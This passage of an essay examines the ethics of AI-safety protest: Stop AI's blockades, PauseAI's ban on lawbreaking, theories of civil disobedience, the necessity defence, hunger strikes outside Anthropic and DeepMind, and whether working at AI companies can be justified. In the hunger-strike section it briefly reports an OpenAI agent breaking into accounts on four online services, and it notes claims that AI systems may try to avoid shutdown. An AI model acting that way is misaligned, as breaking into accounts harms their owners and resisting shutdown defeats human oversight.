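By then Stop AI had lost Kirchner, one of its founders, in circumstances that alarmed its members. In November 2025, he allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders, during an internal dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Goldman reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". On 21 November, OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. Kirchner missed a court hearing the same day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. He announced that he had left the group, then disappeared, and was still missing in April 2026.

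Stop AI reacted quickly, posting a public warning on 22 November that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The warning suggests that the group cared more about the people at risk than about its image. In KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025), Hall, by then the interim leader, repeated that the group was nonviolent. Once Kirchner had gone, his former friends could no longer influence him. Months later, Kaufmyn turned to a livestream camera at a press conference and pleaded with him to get in touch.

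Short deadlines make nonviolence harder to maintain. Kaufmyn said in 2025 that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. Someone who believes this and sees a year of blockades change nothing may conclude that the tactics were too mild, when perhaps no small group could have succeeded in that time. Civil disobedience also gives people practice in deciding which rules don't apply to them. But Kaufmyn held the same belief, broke the same laws, and went to jail without threatening anyone, so one founder's alleged threats are poor evidence that blockades lead to violence.

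Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, agrees with PauseAI that organised protest gives frightened people "something other than violence to do". But this can help only people who stay in the group. Stop AI says that Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is accused of firebombing Altman's home, once joined its public forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. The rule kept violent talk off the forum, but it may also have ended the group's best chance to argue with him.

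A group can also have loose control over its better-known members. Stop AI said in April 2026 that it had removed both founders the previous year. But Reichstadter spoke at its press conference for Kaufmyn's trial, and reporters still associated him with the group when police arrested him in November.

### Why PauseAI forbids lawbreaking

Kirchner and Reichstadter both took part in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law in protest, which PauseAI rejects. She describes her own work as democratic change by democratic means.

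Legality is a convenient line because a moderator can usually tell whether a plan is legal, whereas people can argue at length about whether blocking a car is violent. The rule also reassures politicians who would not want to meet a defendant. Lawful protests can also be large. In March 2026, protesters marched past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI without blockading them, and Futurism reported that an organiser called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history.

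But the rule treats a sit-in and a firebombing as the same kind of offence, and it drives away people who think the danger calls for more than marching. Alistair, in *Alistair's Shortform*, asks why people who want to pause AI aren't turning to civil disobedience. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, likewise sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. PauseAI could reply that urgency is a reason to choose the tactics that work best, and that research on whether disruption works is too mixed to show which those are. Its rule makes sense as a policy for one organisation, but it would be much less convincing as a claim that nobody may ever break the law over AI.

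### Rawls, Brownlee and Delmas

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of when citizens may break the law in protest. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or a government policy. The protesters act openly and accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the legal system in general and are appealing to the majority's sense of justice rather than making threats. They need not break the law they object to, so blocking a road to protest a war can count as civil disobedience.

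Rawls also set conditions for when such an act is justified. The injustice must be serious and clear, and the protesters must normally have tried ordinary political appeals in good faith and failed. They must also consider what would happen if every group with an equally good case did the same.

The February blockade fits Rawls's definition well. The protesters announced what they were doing through a bullhorn, hurt nobody and waited for the police, and Kaufmyn served her sentence. Pleading not guilty was consistent with accepting punishment, because a defendant can argue that her act was lawful and still serve her sentence without resisting if the court disagrees.

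It is harder to show that the injustice is clear. Rawls had in mind violations of equal basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote, which anyone can recognise. He thought unfair economic policies were usually a worse reason for disobedience, because judging them depends on disputed theories and extensive statistics. Judging the danger from AI also depends on disputed theories. Protesters can answer that the injustice lies in exposing people to a risk of death without asking them, and that people can see this without knowing the exact odds. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke in support of Kaufmyn, said the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". This is a real grievance if the risk is substantial, but many people doubt that it is, or that there is any risk at all.

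Kimberley Brownlee, in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), drops several of Rawls's requirements. She defines civil disobedience as a conscientious breach of law that communicates opposition to a law or policy, and she requires enough restraint from protesters that they keep trying to persuade. They need not give advance warning, since the police could then prevent the protest. They also need not welcome punishment, and limited force may be compatible with civility. She argues that people have a moral right to civil disobedience even when their cause is mistaken. On this view, whether Kaufmyn deserved jail does not depend on whether she was right about extinction, which is helpful because no court could settle that question.

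Candice Delmas goes further in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). She argues that *uncivil* disobedience, which may be secret, evasive, offensive or violent, can sometimes be justified, and that the duties people cite as reasons to obey the law can also require them to break it. These include a duty to rescue people in grave danger when this doesn't require unreasonable sacrifice. She defends some leaks of government secrets and the smuggling of people to safety, which both depend on secrecy. An employee who secretly copied proof that her company was hiding a dangerous AI system might have a strong case on Delmas's account but a weak one on Rawls's. Delmas also expects people to choose the least harmful effective course, so her account gives little support to firebombing. Stop AI's blockades hardly need her account, because their purpose was to attract public attention.

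### A private company and the remaining lawful means

Rawls wrote about protests aimed at governments, but OpenAI is a company, and only governments can enact the ban Stop AI wants. Chaining a company's doors also affects people such as receptionists, who have no say in the matter. Still, protests against private businesses can be justified. In 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in a Woolworth's in Greensboro, North Carolina. The shop was private, and its managers were responsible for the practice the students opposed. AI companies likewise decide what to build where governments have left the decision to them. They seem a proper target as long as the protest puts pressure mainly on the people who decide, rather than on staff, visitors or neighbours. Blocking an office on a Saturday met this condition rather well because the office was closed, but that also meant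 the blockade prevented very little work.

It is more doubtful that lawful means had run out. Rawls required protesters only to have good reason to think that further appeals would fail, not to exhaust every possibility. In February 2025 the AI protesters could point to one defeat in one state, the governor's veto five months earlier of SB 1047, a modest California bill. The case for giving up on lawful means has weakened since then, because ControlAI has persuaded more than 100 British lawmakers to back its campaign and the head of Anthropic has called for companies and countries to pace the technology's development.

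The protesters could reply that lawful speech is useful only if somebody hears it. When Stop AI held a press conference at City Hall before the trial, Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came in response to its press release. Kaufmyn's jail sentence, by contrast, made news as far away as Israel. That difference matters to a movement that has a few dozen members and believes it has three years left. It supports the blockade as a way to be heard, but not the claim that nothing lawful could have helped.

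### The necessity defence in California

The necessity defence is a plea that the defendant committed a crime to prevent a greater harm. It is the law's version of a lesser-evil justification. Under California's standard jury instruction, the defendant must prove six things, each to the standard of being more likely than not. Most have a close counterpart in the moral conditions for crossing a threshold:

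| What the defendant must prove | Moral counterpart |
|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else | The threatened harm is grave and close |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | Nothing less wrongful would have worked |
| Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided | The harm averted outweighs the harm done |
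| She actually believed the act was necessary | She is sincere |
| A reasonable person would have believed so too | Her evidence would convince others |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | She did not create the danger that she relies on |

Kaufmyn had little difficulty with some of these requirements. She was obviously sincere, she had not built any AI systems at OpenAI, and chaining the door of a closed office is far less dangerous than extinction.

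The emergency is harder to prove. A prosecutor can point out that nobody was going to die that weekend. Reichstadter answers that the companies are pushing humanity towards a cliff and "no one knows how close that edge is". He has a point, because imminence matters mainly because it shows there is no time to do anything else, and the last chance to prevent a disaster sometimes comes long before the disaster. A kidnapped woman whose captor plans to kill her next week may break a window to escape today if he will never leave her alone again. But she knows today is her only chance. If not knowing the date were enough, every day would be an emergency, and the requirement would exclude nothing. Walzer's idea of supreme emergency raises the same problem for a government deciding whether to bomb a data centre.

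The requirement of no legal alternative corresponds to the rule that an act's benefit is only what it adds to the best lawful option. This was a serious problem for the defence, because the protesters could have legally held the same signs and made the same speeches on the sidewalk, a few feet from the door. To prove the chain was necessary, they would have to show that it did something the speeches could not.

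The reasonable-belief requirement applies to whether the act would work as well as to the danger. A reasonable person might accept the 20% chance of extinction that Stop AI's members quote from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and still not believe that sitting outside an empty office would prevent it. On slim chances, the law is closer to the likely-rescue reading than to the expected-lives reading. A defendant who told the court that her blockade had a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people would be admitting that she could not prove her defence.

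### Why courts usually refuse protesters

American judges often bar protesters from arguing necessity to a jury. The leading federal case is *United States v. Schoon*, which the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals decided in 1991. Protesters had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood and refused to leave, to protest American spending on the war in El Salvador. The court distinguished direct civil disobedience, in which people break the law they object to or prevent its execution in a particular case, from indirect civil disobedience, in which they break some other law. It held that the necessity defence is never available for indirect civil disobedience against government policy.

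The court reasoned that a policy Congress has lawfully adopted cannot count as a legal harm. It added that blocking a tax office does not end a war, since someone else would first have to change the policy, and that protesters always have a legal alternative because they can petition Congress.

*Schoon* does not bind California's courts when they apply state law, and OpenAI's plans are not an act of Congress, but the reasoning about cause and effect still fits these protests. Kirchner said the protesters would try to stop OpenAI from building its system, which sounds direct. Kaufmyn said she wanted to sound the alarm, which works only if other people respond. The court's last reason is less persuasive, because if asking the legislature always counts as an adequate alternative, the defence would fail even for protesters who had spent 30 years asking, or who would all die before the next vote.

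An appeals court in Washington State was more receptive in *State v. Ward* (2019). In 2016, the climate activist Ken Ward had closed a valve on a pipeline carrying oil from Canada's tar sands. The trial judge would not let him argue necessity, and a jury convicted him of burglary. The appeals court overturned the conviction. It did not decide whether closing the valve was necessary, but it held that Ward had been entitled to put the defence to the jury because he had offered evidence of the harm from climate change and of decades of lawful environmental work that had mostly failed.

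Ward had two advantages over Stop AI. His act physically stopped some oil from flowing, while the chain stopped almost nothing, and he could support his fears with measurements of warming that had already begun. But a direct effect doesn't guarantee leniency. Fortune's *Gen Z activist gets jail time for liberating chickens from Perdue plant* (2025) reports that a Californian received 90 days in jail for taking four chickens from a poultry plant, even though she had certainly removed them from danger.

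A blockade can be morally justified as civil disobedience even if a judge is right to reject the plea of necessity. The plea requires the act itself to prevent the harm, but Rawls and Brownlee defend acts that persuade other people to prevent it.

### How much must be at stake

Some people think that in a democracy only a catastrophe can justify breaking the law. Legislators and voters disagree about AI, and a person who chains a company's doors shut puts her own judgement above theirs. Joseph Raz argued in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that citizens of a liberal state have no right to civil disobedience, because they have a right to take part in politics, though he accepted that disobedience is sometimes the right choice. Whatever standard we adopt must also apply to causes we dislike. A low threshold for people who fear AI would also apply to the thousands of Americans who blocked the doors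 of abortion clinics in the 1980s and 1990s in the sincere belief that they were preventing mass murder.

The case for a lower threshold begins with the fact that some lawbreaking does little harm. Thomson thinks we may break into a stranger's box to save one child, and the necessity defence requires only that the act not create a greater danger than it avoids. Courts have been far stricter about killing. In 1884, English judges convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, though they might otherwise have starved. Some philosophers, including A. John Simmons, deny that most citizens have any general duty to obey the law. On this view, a trespasser has to justify only what she does to the people affected.

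Protesters also routinely break trespass laws over much smaller stakes. *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Americans who risked arrest over construction in their own communities. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that others, worried about pensions, surveillance and military uses of AI, blocked the door of Nasdaq's New York site on the day of Anthropic's share sale. One may disagree with these protesters, but they no more needed to expect a massacre to justify trespassing than the students in Greensboro did, and it would be odd to say otherwise.

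A catastrophic threshold would not give its supporters the result they want. If the threshold is measured in expected lives saved, a minute reduction in the risk of extinction would meet it, and any protester could claim to have made one. If it instead requires that the act be likely to prevent extinction, no sit-in would qualify, because none is likely to do that by itself.

So the threshold for a blockade like the one in February 2025 should be low, but it should rise with the harm a blockade does to other people. Many of the clinic protesters seriously harmed patients with an urgent need by stopping them from reaching a doctor, while the owner of a chained, empty office loses a little time and money. Chaining the doors while employees were inside, or cutting the power to a data centre that hospitals rely on, would need a much stronger justification, including good evidence that it would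 work.

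## Hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 1 September 2025, six months after he chained shut OpenAI's front door, Guido Reichstadter began a lawful hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. A hunger strike can raise questions about moral constraints even though it injures only the striker, because critics call it coercive and some philosophers think we have duties to ourselves.

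### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports that Reichstadter, 45, demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to halt the worldwide race through international negotiations. He also demanded that its head, Dario Amodei, explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. He left a letter for Amodei with a security guard and said he would continue his strike until Amodei agreed to meet him. Two weeks later, the company had not responded publicly.

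Within days, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked for less than Reichstadter did; he wanted DeepMind to halt development if other companies also paused. He fainted after about a week and stopped on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet continued for a time. Reichstadter ended his fast after 30 days, and both companies continued developing AI.

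In late November 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, began another strike outside Anthropic. He was in his tenth day on 2 December, according to Pho. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. Anthropic could put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or halt all AI work and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. Callender would also stop if a treaty against further AI development were ratified, or if California or the federal government acted to halt recursive self-improvement. The other four conditions are that he finds a better use for his time, somebody produces a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours, or his health falls below limits he has set.

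Anthropic did not immediately reply when Davis (2026) asked it about the protest for *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*. The warning is the most modest of the demands on the company, which had already told investors in its share prospectus that AI could end humanity. Callender still wanted the warning to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all try to gain resources or avoid being shut down, and to mention an OpenAI agent that had broken into accounts on four online services.

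Going without food for weeks is dangerous even for a young person. Ten Irish republican prisoners died on hunger strike in 1981. Middle East Eye's *Final Palestine Action hunger striker ends protest following organ failure* describes a 22-year-old prisoner in Britain whose kidneys and liver failed in January 2026, after 17 days without food and three without fluids. His case is not typical, because he had a genetic disorder and had stopped drinking. In Al Jazeera's *Gravely ill pro-Palestine activist ends hunger, thirst strike in UK prison* (2026), an emergency doctor warns that the risk rises when a striker stops, because eating again can be fatal without proper care. Lasting damage may take years to show.

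Protesters on a street may also have less medical help than prisoners. *Ethical challenges in health care during collective hunger strikes* (Haselwarter, Kuehlmeyer and Wild, 2024) points out that medical guidelines deal almost entirely with strikes in detention. Callender's health limits are a sensible precaution, but hunger can impair judgement, and a striker who enforces his own limits may be tempted to loosen them.

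It is hard to find any result besides publicity. Trazzi later made a 22-minute documentary, and in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* he says that national news outlets covered the London strike and that some DeepMind employees supported it. He offers the film as evidence that the strike did more good than harm. He is not a neutral judge, and those employees may already have been worried about AI.

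### Whether self-starvation coerces other people

Critics see a hunger strike as similar to threatening self-harm to control someone else's decision. If a man tells his former wife that he will stop taking his heart medicine unless she comes back to him, he wrongs her, even though he hasn't touched her and his death would be his own choice. He is using her concern for his life to control a decision that belongs to her. In the discussion of *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, one reader called a hunger strike "borderline violent" because a striker's death would burden the people who build AI with guilt and they would take it as a personal attack.

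Some defenders of hunger strikes accept part of this. In *The Right to Hunger Strike*, Delmas (2023) argues that prisoners have a right to strike even though hunger strikes are coercive and starving oneself is a form of violence. A mugger demands your money or your life, whereas a hunger striker demands "your money or *my* life". The striker's threat works only on someone who has a reason to keep the striker alive. Prison authorities have such a reason because they have a duty to care for the people they lock up, and a prisoner who starves makes that duty hard to fulfil.

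Anthropic has no such duty towards a stranger on the sidewalk. He can go home whenever he likes, and the company can keep training its models whether he does or not. A sceptic in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* thought the strike could not possibly coerce the company and was unlikely to win much attention, so it looked closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest. The word "delusional" is unfair if it refers to the fear of extinction, which many AI researchers share, but it is reasonable to ask whether the belief that fasting will help is delusional.

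Hunger strikes in general have a better record than the sceptic implies. Delmas cites a study of thousands of strikes between 1906 and 2004, in which 75.5% had some positive outcome. The rate was lower in prisons, at 48.6%, so a duty of care can't be the only thing that makes strikes work. But the records probably miss many failed fasts, as they do failed peaceful campaigns. Prisoners have also often asked for things an official can grant quickly, such as blankets, phone calls and medical care, whereas an AI company would have to close most of its business to grant Callender's largest demand.

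Delmas uses "coercion" for any way, wrongful or not, of constraining what someone else does. Strikes and boycotts are coercive in this sense, so a constraint against coercion has to forbid something narrower. She suggests looking at what the target is being pressured to do. A prisoner who goes on hunger strike for decent medical care gives the authorities an extra reason to do what they should already be doing. But when the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik went on hunger strike for a better games console, he was demanding something nobody had a duty to give him.

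By this test, the pressure to print a warning seems acceptable, because a company that tells investors its technology could end humanity has some reason to tell its customers too. But Callender and Anthropic disagree about whether the company should abandon AI research, and his hunger strike can't settle that. A supporter of faster AI development could starve himself until Anthropic dropped its safety tests, and his death would be just as terrible. Delmas quotes an Australian minister who similarly complained that if he gave in to one asylum seeker on hunger strike, hundreds or thousands more would stop eating the next day.

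The usual reply to the charge of coercion is that the striker only adds moral pressure. The company can still refuse, and the public can conclude that the striker is foolish. A second reader of *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* observed that people who fear AI already try to make its developers feel guilty by accusing them of threatening everyone's life. That is true, but even a developer who has examined the accusation and rejected it as false may feel responsible if a striker dies outside her office.

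In Faculti's *Fragility as strength* (2022), the political theorist Guy Aitchison discusses the communicative and expressive roles of hunger strikes as well as their coercive one. Machin, in *Performances of Death*, argues that the suffragette Marion Wallace-Dunlop's strike in a British prison in 1909 helped to create the identity of the disciplined "true suffragette". A strike can therefore matter to a movement even if its opponent ignores it. But this could also increase the risk to strikers' health, because a group that admires fasting gives its members a reason to fast for longer.

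### Gandhi's distinction

Mohandas Gandhi fasted many times during India's struggle for independence, but he disapproved of many hunger strikes. According to Delmas, he saw those of the suffragettes and the Irish republicans as violent and close to blackmail, and saw his own fasts as attempts to persuade his fellow Indians. He thought a person should fast only against someone who loves him, and only to reform that person, not to extract a benefit. A son could fast to cure his father of a vice but not to get an inheritance.

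The distinction is useful, but it concerns what the person fasting intends, and the effect on others can be quite different. In 1932 Gandhi fasted against a British plan to let the people then called untouchables elect some representatives separately. Their leader, B. R. Ambedkar, wanted the separate elections but gave them up within days, and afterwards complained bitterly about the position Gandhi had put him in. If Gandhi had died, Ambedkar's followers might have suffered for it. Gandhi's fast was also harder to resist than a stranger's would have been, because millions of people loved him. In 1939 Gandhi conceded that another of his fasts had been coercive.

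The AI strikes combine appeals to conscience with pressure. Reichstadter asked for a meeting and an explanation, and told Sheremet he hoped to find "10 people of integrity at Anthropic", an allusion to the ten righteous people who could have saved the biblical city of Sodom. Trazzi's opening statement, reproduced in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, appeals to the company's employees as well as its managers. Both men were trying to reach people's consciences, while Callender has spoken more openly of pressure. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, quotes him as saying that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for 40 days or more.

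Bad press is a mild kind of coercion that companies routinely face from newspapers. The threat of a death would be more serious, but Callender has said he will stop if his health gets bad enough, so Anthropic can wait. Such limits make a strike safer but also less coercive. A striker who removed them would have more power over the company's staff, and the complaint about the heart medicine would apply to him much more closely.

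### The duty not to destroy oneself

Thomas Aquinas held that killing oneself is always wrong, partly because it injures one's community. Kant thought that a person who kills himself to escape suffering treats himself merely as a means. Other philosophers doubt that anyone can owe a duty to himself. The American philosopher Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that someone to whom we owe a duty can release us from it, so a person could cancel a duty to himself whenever it became inconvenient. A Kantian would answer that the duty is to respect the humanity in oneself, and that a person has no authority to waive it.

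Even if there is such a duty, most hunger strikers don't intend to die. They risk their health, as firefighters do, but a firefighter breathes smoke only as a side effect of her work. A hunger striker needs his body to weaken, because nobody would notice a fast that did him no harm. In that respect he resembles the surgeon who uses one patient's body to save five others, except that the body is his own and he has agreed to it. When Terence MacSwiney, the Lord Mayor of Cork, died on hunger strike in a British prison in 1920, Catholic theologians disagreed about whether his death was suicide.

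Kant was unsure how far the duty went. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he left open whether a man who goes to certain death to save his country is murdering himself or is a hero. A threshold deontologist should set a much lower threshold for sacrificing oneself than for sacrificing someone else, because a volunteer has no complaint about how others have treated him. We admire a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save two friends, but it would be wrong for someone else to throw him on it.

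High stakes can make it permissible to give up one's own life, and the threshold may be as low as one other life. That makes counting expected lives even more dangerous here than it is for violence. If one expected life is enough, a death would only have to reduce the risk of extinction by one in eight billion, and a frightened person can persuade herself that almost anything would do that. She should compare her death with what she could do by staying alive. The decades of work she could still do matter more if the world really is in danger.

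Delmas is right that people outside prison are normally free to fast for any reason, unless they are mentally incompetent. But a fast can be unwise even when someone has the right to undertake it, and it can affect other people. A striker's family may have to care for him for years. Public strikes also attract imitators. Trazzi began his in support of Reichstadter, a 71-year-old woman who sat with Reichstadter said she might start her own, and a second protester joined Callender for a planned four-day fast. Someone who already wants to die could take the cause as a reason to do so, and would need care rather than supporters.

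### Why the same strike can look proportionate or reckless

Imagine two 22-year-old women, each of whom would otherwise live another 60 years. They are considering identical hunger strikes, each with a 1% chance (an invented figure) of killing the striker. The first woman thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone two years from now, and the second thinks there is a 90% chance.

The first woman can expect to live about 59 more years, so a 1% risk of death shortens her expected life by about seven months. The second can expect fewer than eight more years, so the same risk shortens hers by about one month. The second woman's estimate of the risk of extinction is also 90 times as high, so a strike that removed a fixed fraction of that risk would reduce it 90 times as much by her estimate. Her ratio of expected benefit to expected loss is therefore nearly 700 times the first woman's,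 although the two agree completely about what fasting does to the body and how companies respond to protests.

This explains why people who expect AI to end the world soon can find a hunger strike proportionate, and why their parents may be horrified. It doesn't show that the strike is a good idea, even if the higher estimate is right. As with violence, greater fear doesn't make a hunger strike effective or better than the alternatives, some of which wouldn't harm the protester's health.

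The second woman's reasoning also has a flaw that she may not notice. She gives little weight to damage to her future because she doubts that she will have one, but the same reasoning would also justify leaving university or spending all her savings. If she is wrong about AI, she may have to live for 60 years with damaged kidneys. Unlike someone who harms others on the basis of a disputed estimate, she would suffer most of the harm from a mistake herself. But she can't get her health back by changing her mind, and she can predict the harm to her body more confidently than any other effect of the strike.

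## Working for, or funding, a company one thinks may end the world

Reichstadter asked Amodei what gave him the right to risk other people's lives, and the question was fair. If moral constraints bind people who want to stop AI companies, they also bind the people who run, work for or fund those companies. Some of these people say openly that their work could end in disaster.

### A dispute inside the AI safety movement

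Scott Alexander wrote *What Deontological Bars?* because of a disagreement among people who fear AI. Some want to help the least irresponsible company build superintelligence before its rivals do. Others want to pause or ban the research. Each group worries a little that the other is doing something good results can't excuse.

Some people who favor pausing AI development suspect that it is wrong to support any company in the race. If one company's product has a 90% chance of causing catastrophe and another's has 80%, helping the second still looks like endorsing evil. Alexander mentions a Twitter poll that asked whether you would become a concentration camp guard if you could get away with being only 90% as brutal as your average colleague. The prisoners would be slightly better off, but taking the job still seems wrong.

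Some people who work with the companies have doubts about mass activism. To win national elections, campaigners would need simple slogans, short videos, and allies who oppose data centres for unrelated reasons, and they couldn't fully control who joined them. Alexander thinks peaceful groups already put inordinate effort into keeping violent people out. A campaigner replied that this takes little effort once a group has clear rules.

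To settle the dispute, Alexander looks for the principle behind his ban on assassinating bad elected leaders. "Act as you would want everyone to act" explains the ban, but it would also require Ukraine to abolish its army, since the world would be better if every country did so. He then tries "don't be the first to break a norm that generally works". Assassination is rare and states punish it, so an assassin breaks a working norm. If one party constantly murdered the other's leaders, the other might be entitled to retaliate. Alexander denies that America has reached that point with the recent attempts on President Trump's life, but he admits that someone eager to kill could always claim that the norm had collapsed.

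The final version of his rule forbids whatever would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so badly that you would be keeping it while your enemies broke it. He concludes that neither group is currently doing anything the rule forbids. Tens of thousands of people already work for AI companies, so no working norm forbids it, and mass politics is even more common. He is less comfortable about activism, because a movement as unscrupulous as the worst existing ones would break no norm and still seem bad. He also notices that his rule would permit taking the job of the slightly kinder guard.

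That is a serious defect. The ban on assassination works partly like a truce, which can lapse when one side breaks it. But the ban on brutalising prisoners exists for the prisoners' sake, and they have the same complaint however many guards the camp employs. If it wrongs people to help build something that may kill them, the size of the industry can't make it right.

The case against activism is weaker than the case against working for such a company. An engineer who trains a dangerous model is making the thing that might kill people. Someone who organises a lawful rally may slightly raise the chance that a stranger turns violent, but the stranger chooses the violence. If that added risk were enough to forbid the rally, it would also have forbidden most large political movements. Organisers should still take precautions, such as expelling people who call for violence and warning anyone those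 people threaten, as Stop AI did when Sam Kirchner disappeared.

### Whether sincere optimism is an excuse

One critic of Alexander's essay argued that any such bar must depend on what the person believes. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, and a guest who accidentally drops a glass hasn't broken a rule against deliberately smashing your things. On this view, working for an AI company could be forbidden to someone who thinks it is likely to cause great harm, but not to a colleague who sincerely thinks it is safe. The critic added that if only the facts mattered, the supposed bar would actually be consequentialist.

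This is right about lying, but constraints against endangering people are different. In an 1877 essay, the English mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner knows the ship is old and has often needed repairs, but he talks himself out of his doubts, watches it leave with a light heart, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford also thinks the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, so this judgment is not consequentialist.

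An AI developer's optimism therefore excuses her only if she formed it through honest inquiry. A developer who has never looked into the warnings signed by the heads of her own industry is in much the same position as the shipowner.

If the rule depended only on beliefs, it would also bar engineers who worry about the danger and admit those who have never thought about it, so the companies would end up with the most complacent staff. Counting negligence makes the complacent engineers answerable too, but the worried ones still need some other justification, because they know what they may be contributing to.

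In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving a charitable funder to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. He thought there was a double-digit percentage chance that AI would destroy humanity's entire future. He also thought that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing or contributing to the disaster, and that everyone who works there should face this directly.

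### Risking people's lives without asking them

It is normally wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent, though no workable constraint can forbid every risk. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but that others may override it if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone benefits from roads.

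A risk of extinction anywhere near 10% would be vastly greater than the risk from traffic. AI companies can say that everyone will benefit from new medicines and greater wealth, but their owners and employees receive far more of the money than most of the people they endanger, and nobody can escape the danger by refusing to use the product. When individual consent is impossible, a legislature can sometimes decide for everyone, as it does when it licenses a nuclear power station, but failing to forbid something is a much weaker form of approval.

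Carlsmith agrees with much of this. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human, and that the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway.

### "Someone worse will build it"

Many people at Anthropic apparently accept that justification. The researcher who resigned from the company in September said its staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026).

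Working for or funding a careful AI company so that it displaces a reckless one looks like a lesser-evil justification, and in one respect it is better than most, because nobody is sacrificed in the way a surgeon sacrifices a healthy patient to save others. If the risk of extinction falls from 20% to 10% as a result, everyone is safer, and all eight billion people would have reason to agree if they could be asked.

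A new AI company usually joins its rivals instead of replacing them, so it can increase the total risk even if it is safer than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that a reckless company has a 20% chance of causing extinction, a careful one has a 10% chance, and the two risks are independent. If both go ahead, the total risk is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28%. To keep the total at 20%, the careful company would have to bring its rival's risk down to about 11%, perhaps by sharing safety research or winning better laws.

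Even if an action would prevent enough harm to outweigh the harm it causes, a lesser-evil justification fails when there is a less harmful way to achieve the same end, such as an agreement that nobody builds superintelligence yet. A company that joins the race may also make such an agreement harder to reach. California's necessity defence excludes defendants who substantially contributed to the emergency. A company that cites its rivals as the reason to hurry may be contributing in this way, because it gives those rivals a reason to hurry too.

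Carlsmith considers whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If so, perhaps Anthropic should follow the policy it wants everyone to follow, and stop. He answers that some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so they would not join even a coordinated halt. That is a good reason to doubt that one company could end the race by leaving it, but it does not justify going as fast as the least careful competitor. Carlsmith also allows that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out on its own.

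### Williams's chemist

Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has poor health, small children and a wife whose job strains the family. An older colleague can get him a well-paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the post will go instead to another young chemist with no scruples, who will probably push the research with more zeal.

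A utilitarian would think that George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thinks George would be right to refuse. He argues that we are each specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that George can't be expected to set aside the convictions his life is built on whenever other people's plans make that the most useful thing to do.

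But Williams thought the stakes can outweigh integrity. In his companion case, a captain is about to shoot 20 villagers and offers to free 19 of them if a visitor called Jim kills one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has more at stake than Jim. But Jim knows what his act will achieve, while someone who joins an AI company in the hope of making it safer is guessing how much influence she will have.

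Her job there also matters. George could make himself useful only by working slowly on something he hates, whereas Carlsmith hoped to do work that was good in itself. Carlsmith accepts that, to a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever effect her institution has, but he thinks a particular job can counteract that effect. He therefore thinks it could be right to do safety work even at a company that does more harm than good, though he relies mainly on a fairly strong intuition about people he knows. The argument covers far fewer people than the companies employ. It applies much better to a researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour in models than to an engineer who makes them more powerful or someone who sells them.

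A reader complained that Carlsmith's essay made a complete case for not working at Anthropic and then reached the opposite conclusion. The reader thought Carlsmith should work toward an international treaty instead. Carlsmith discusses that option. He strongly supports restraining AI development, but thinks some people must also learn how to make AI safe, since a pause only gives them more time to do so.

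### Investors

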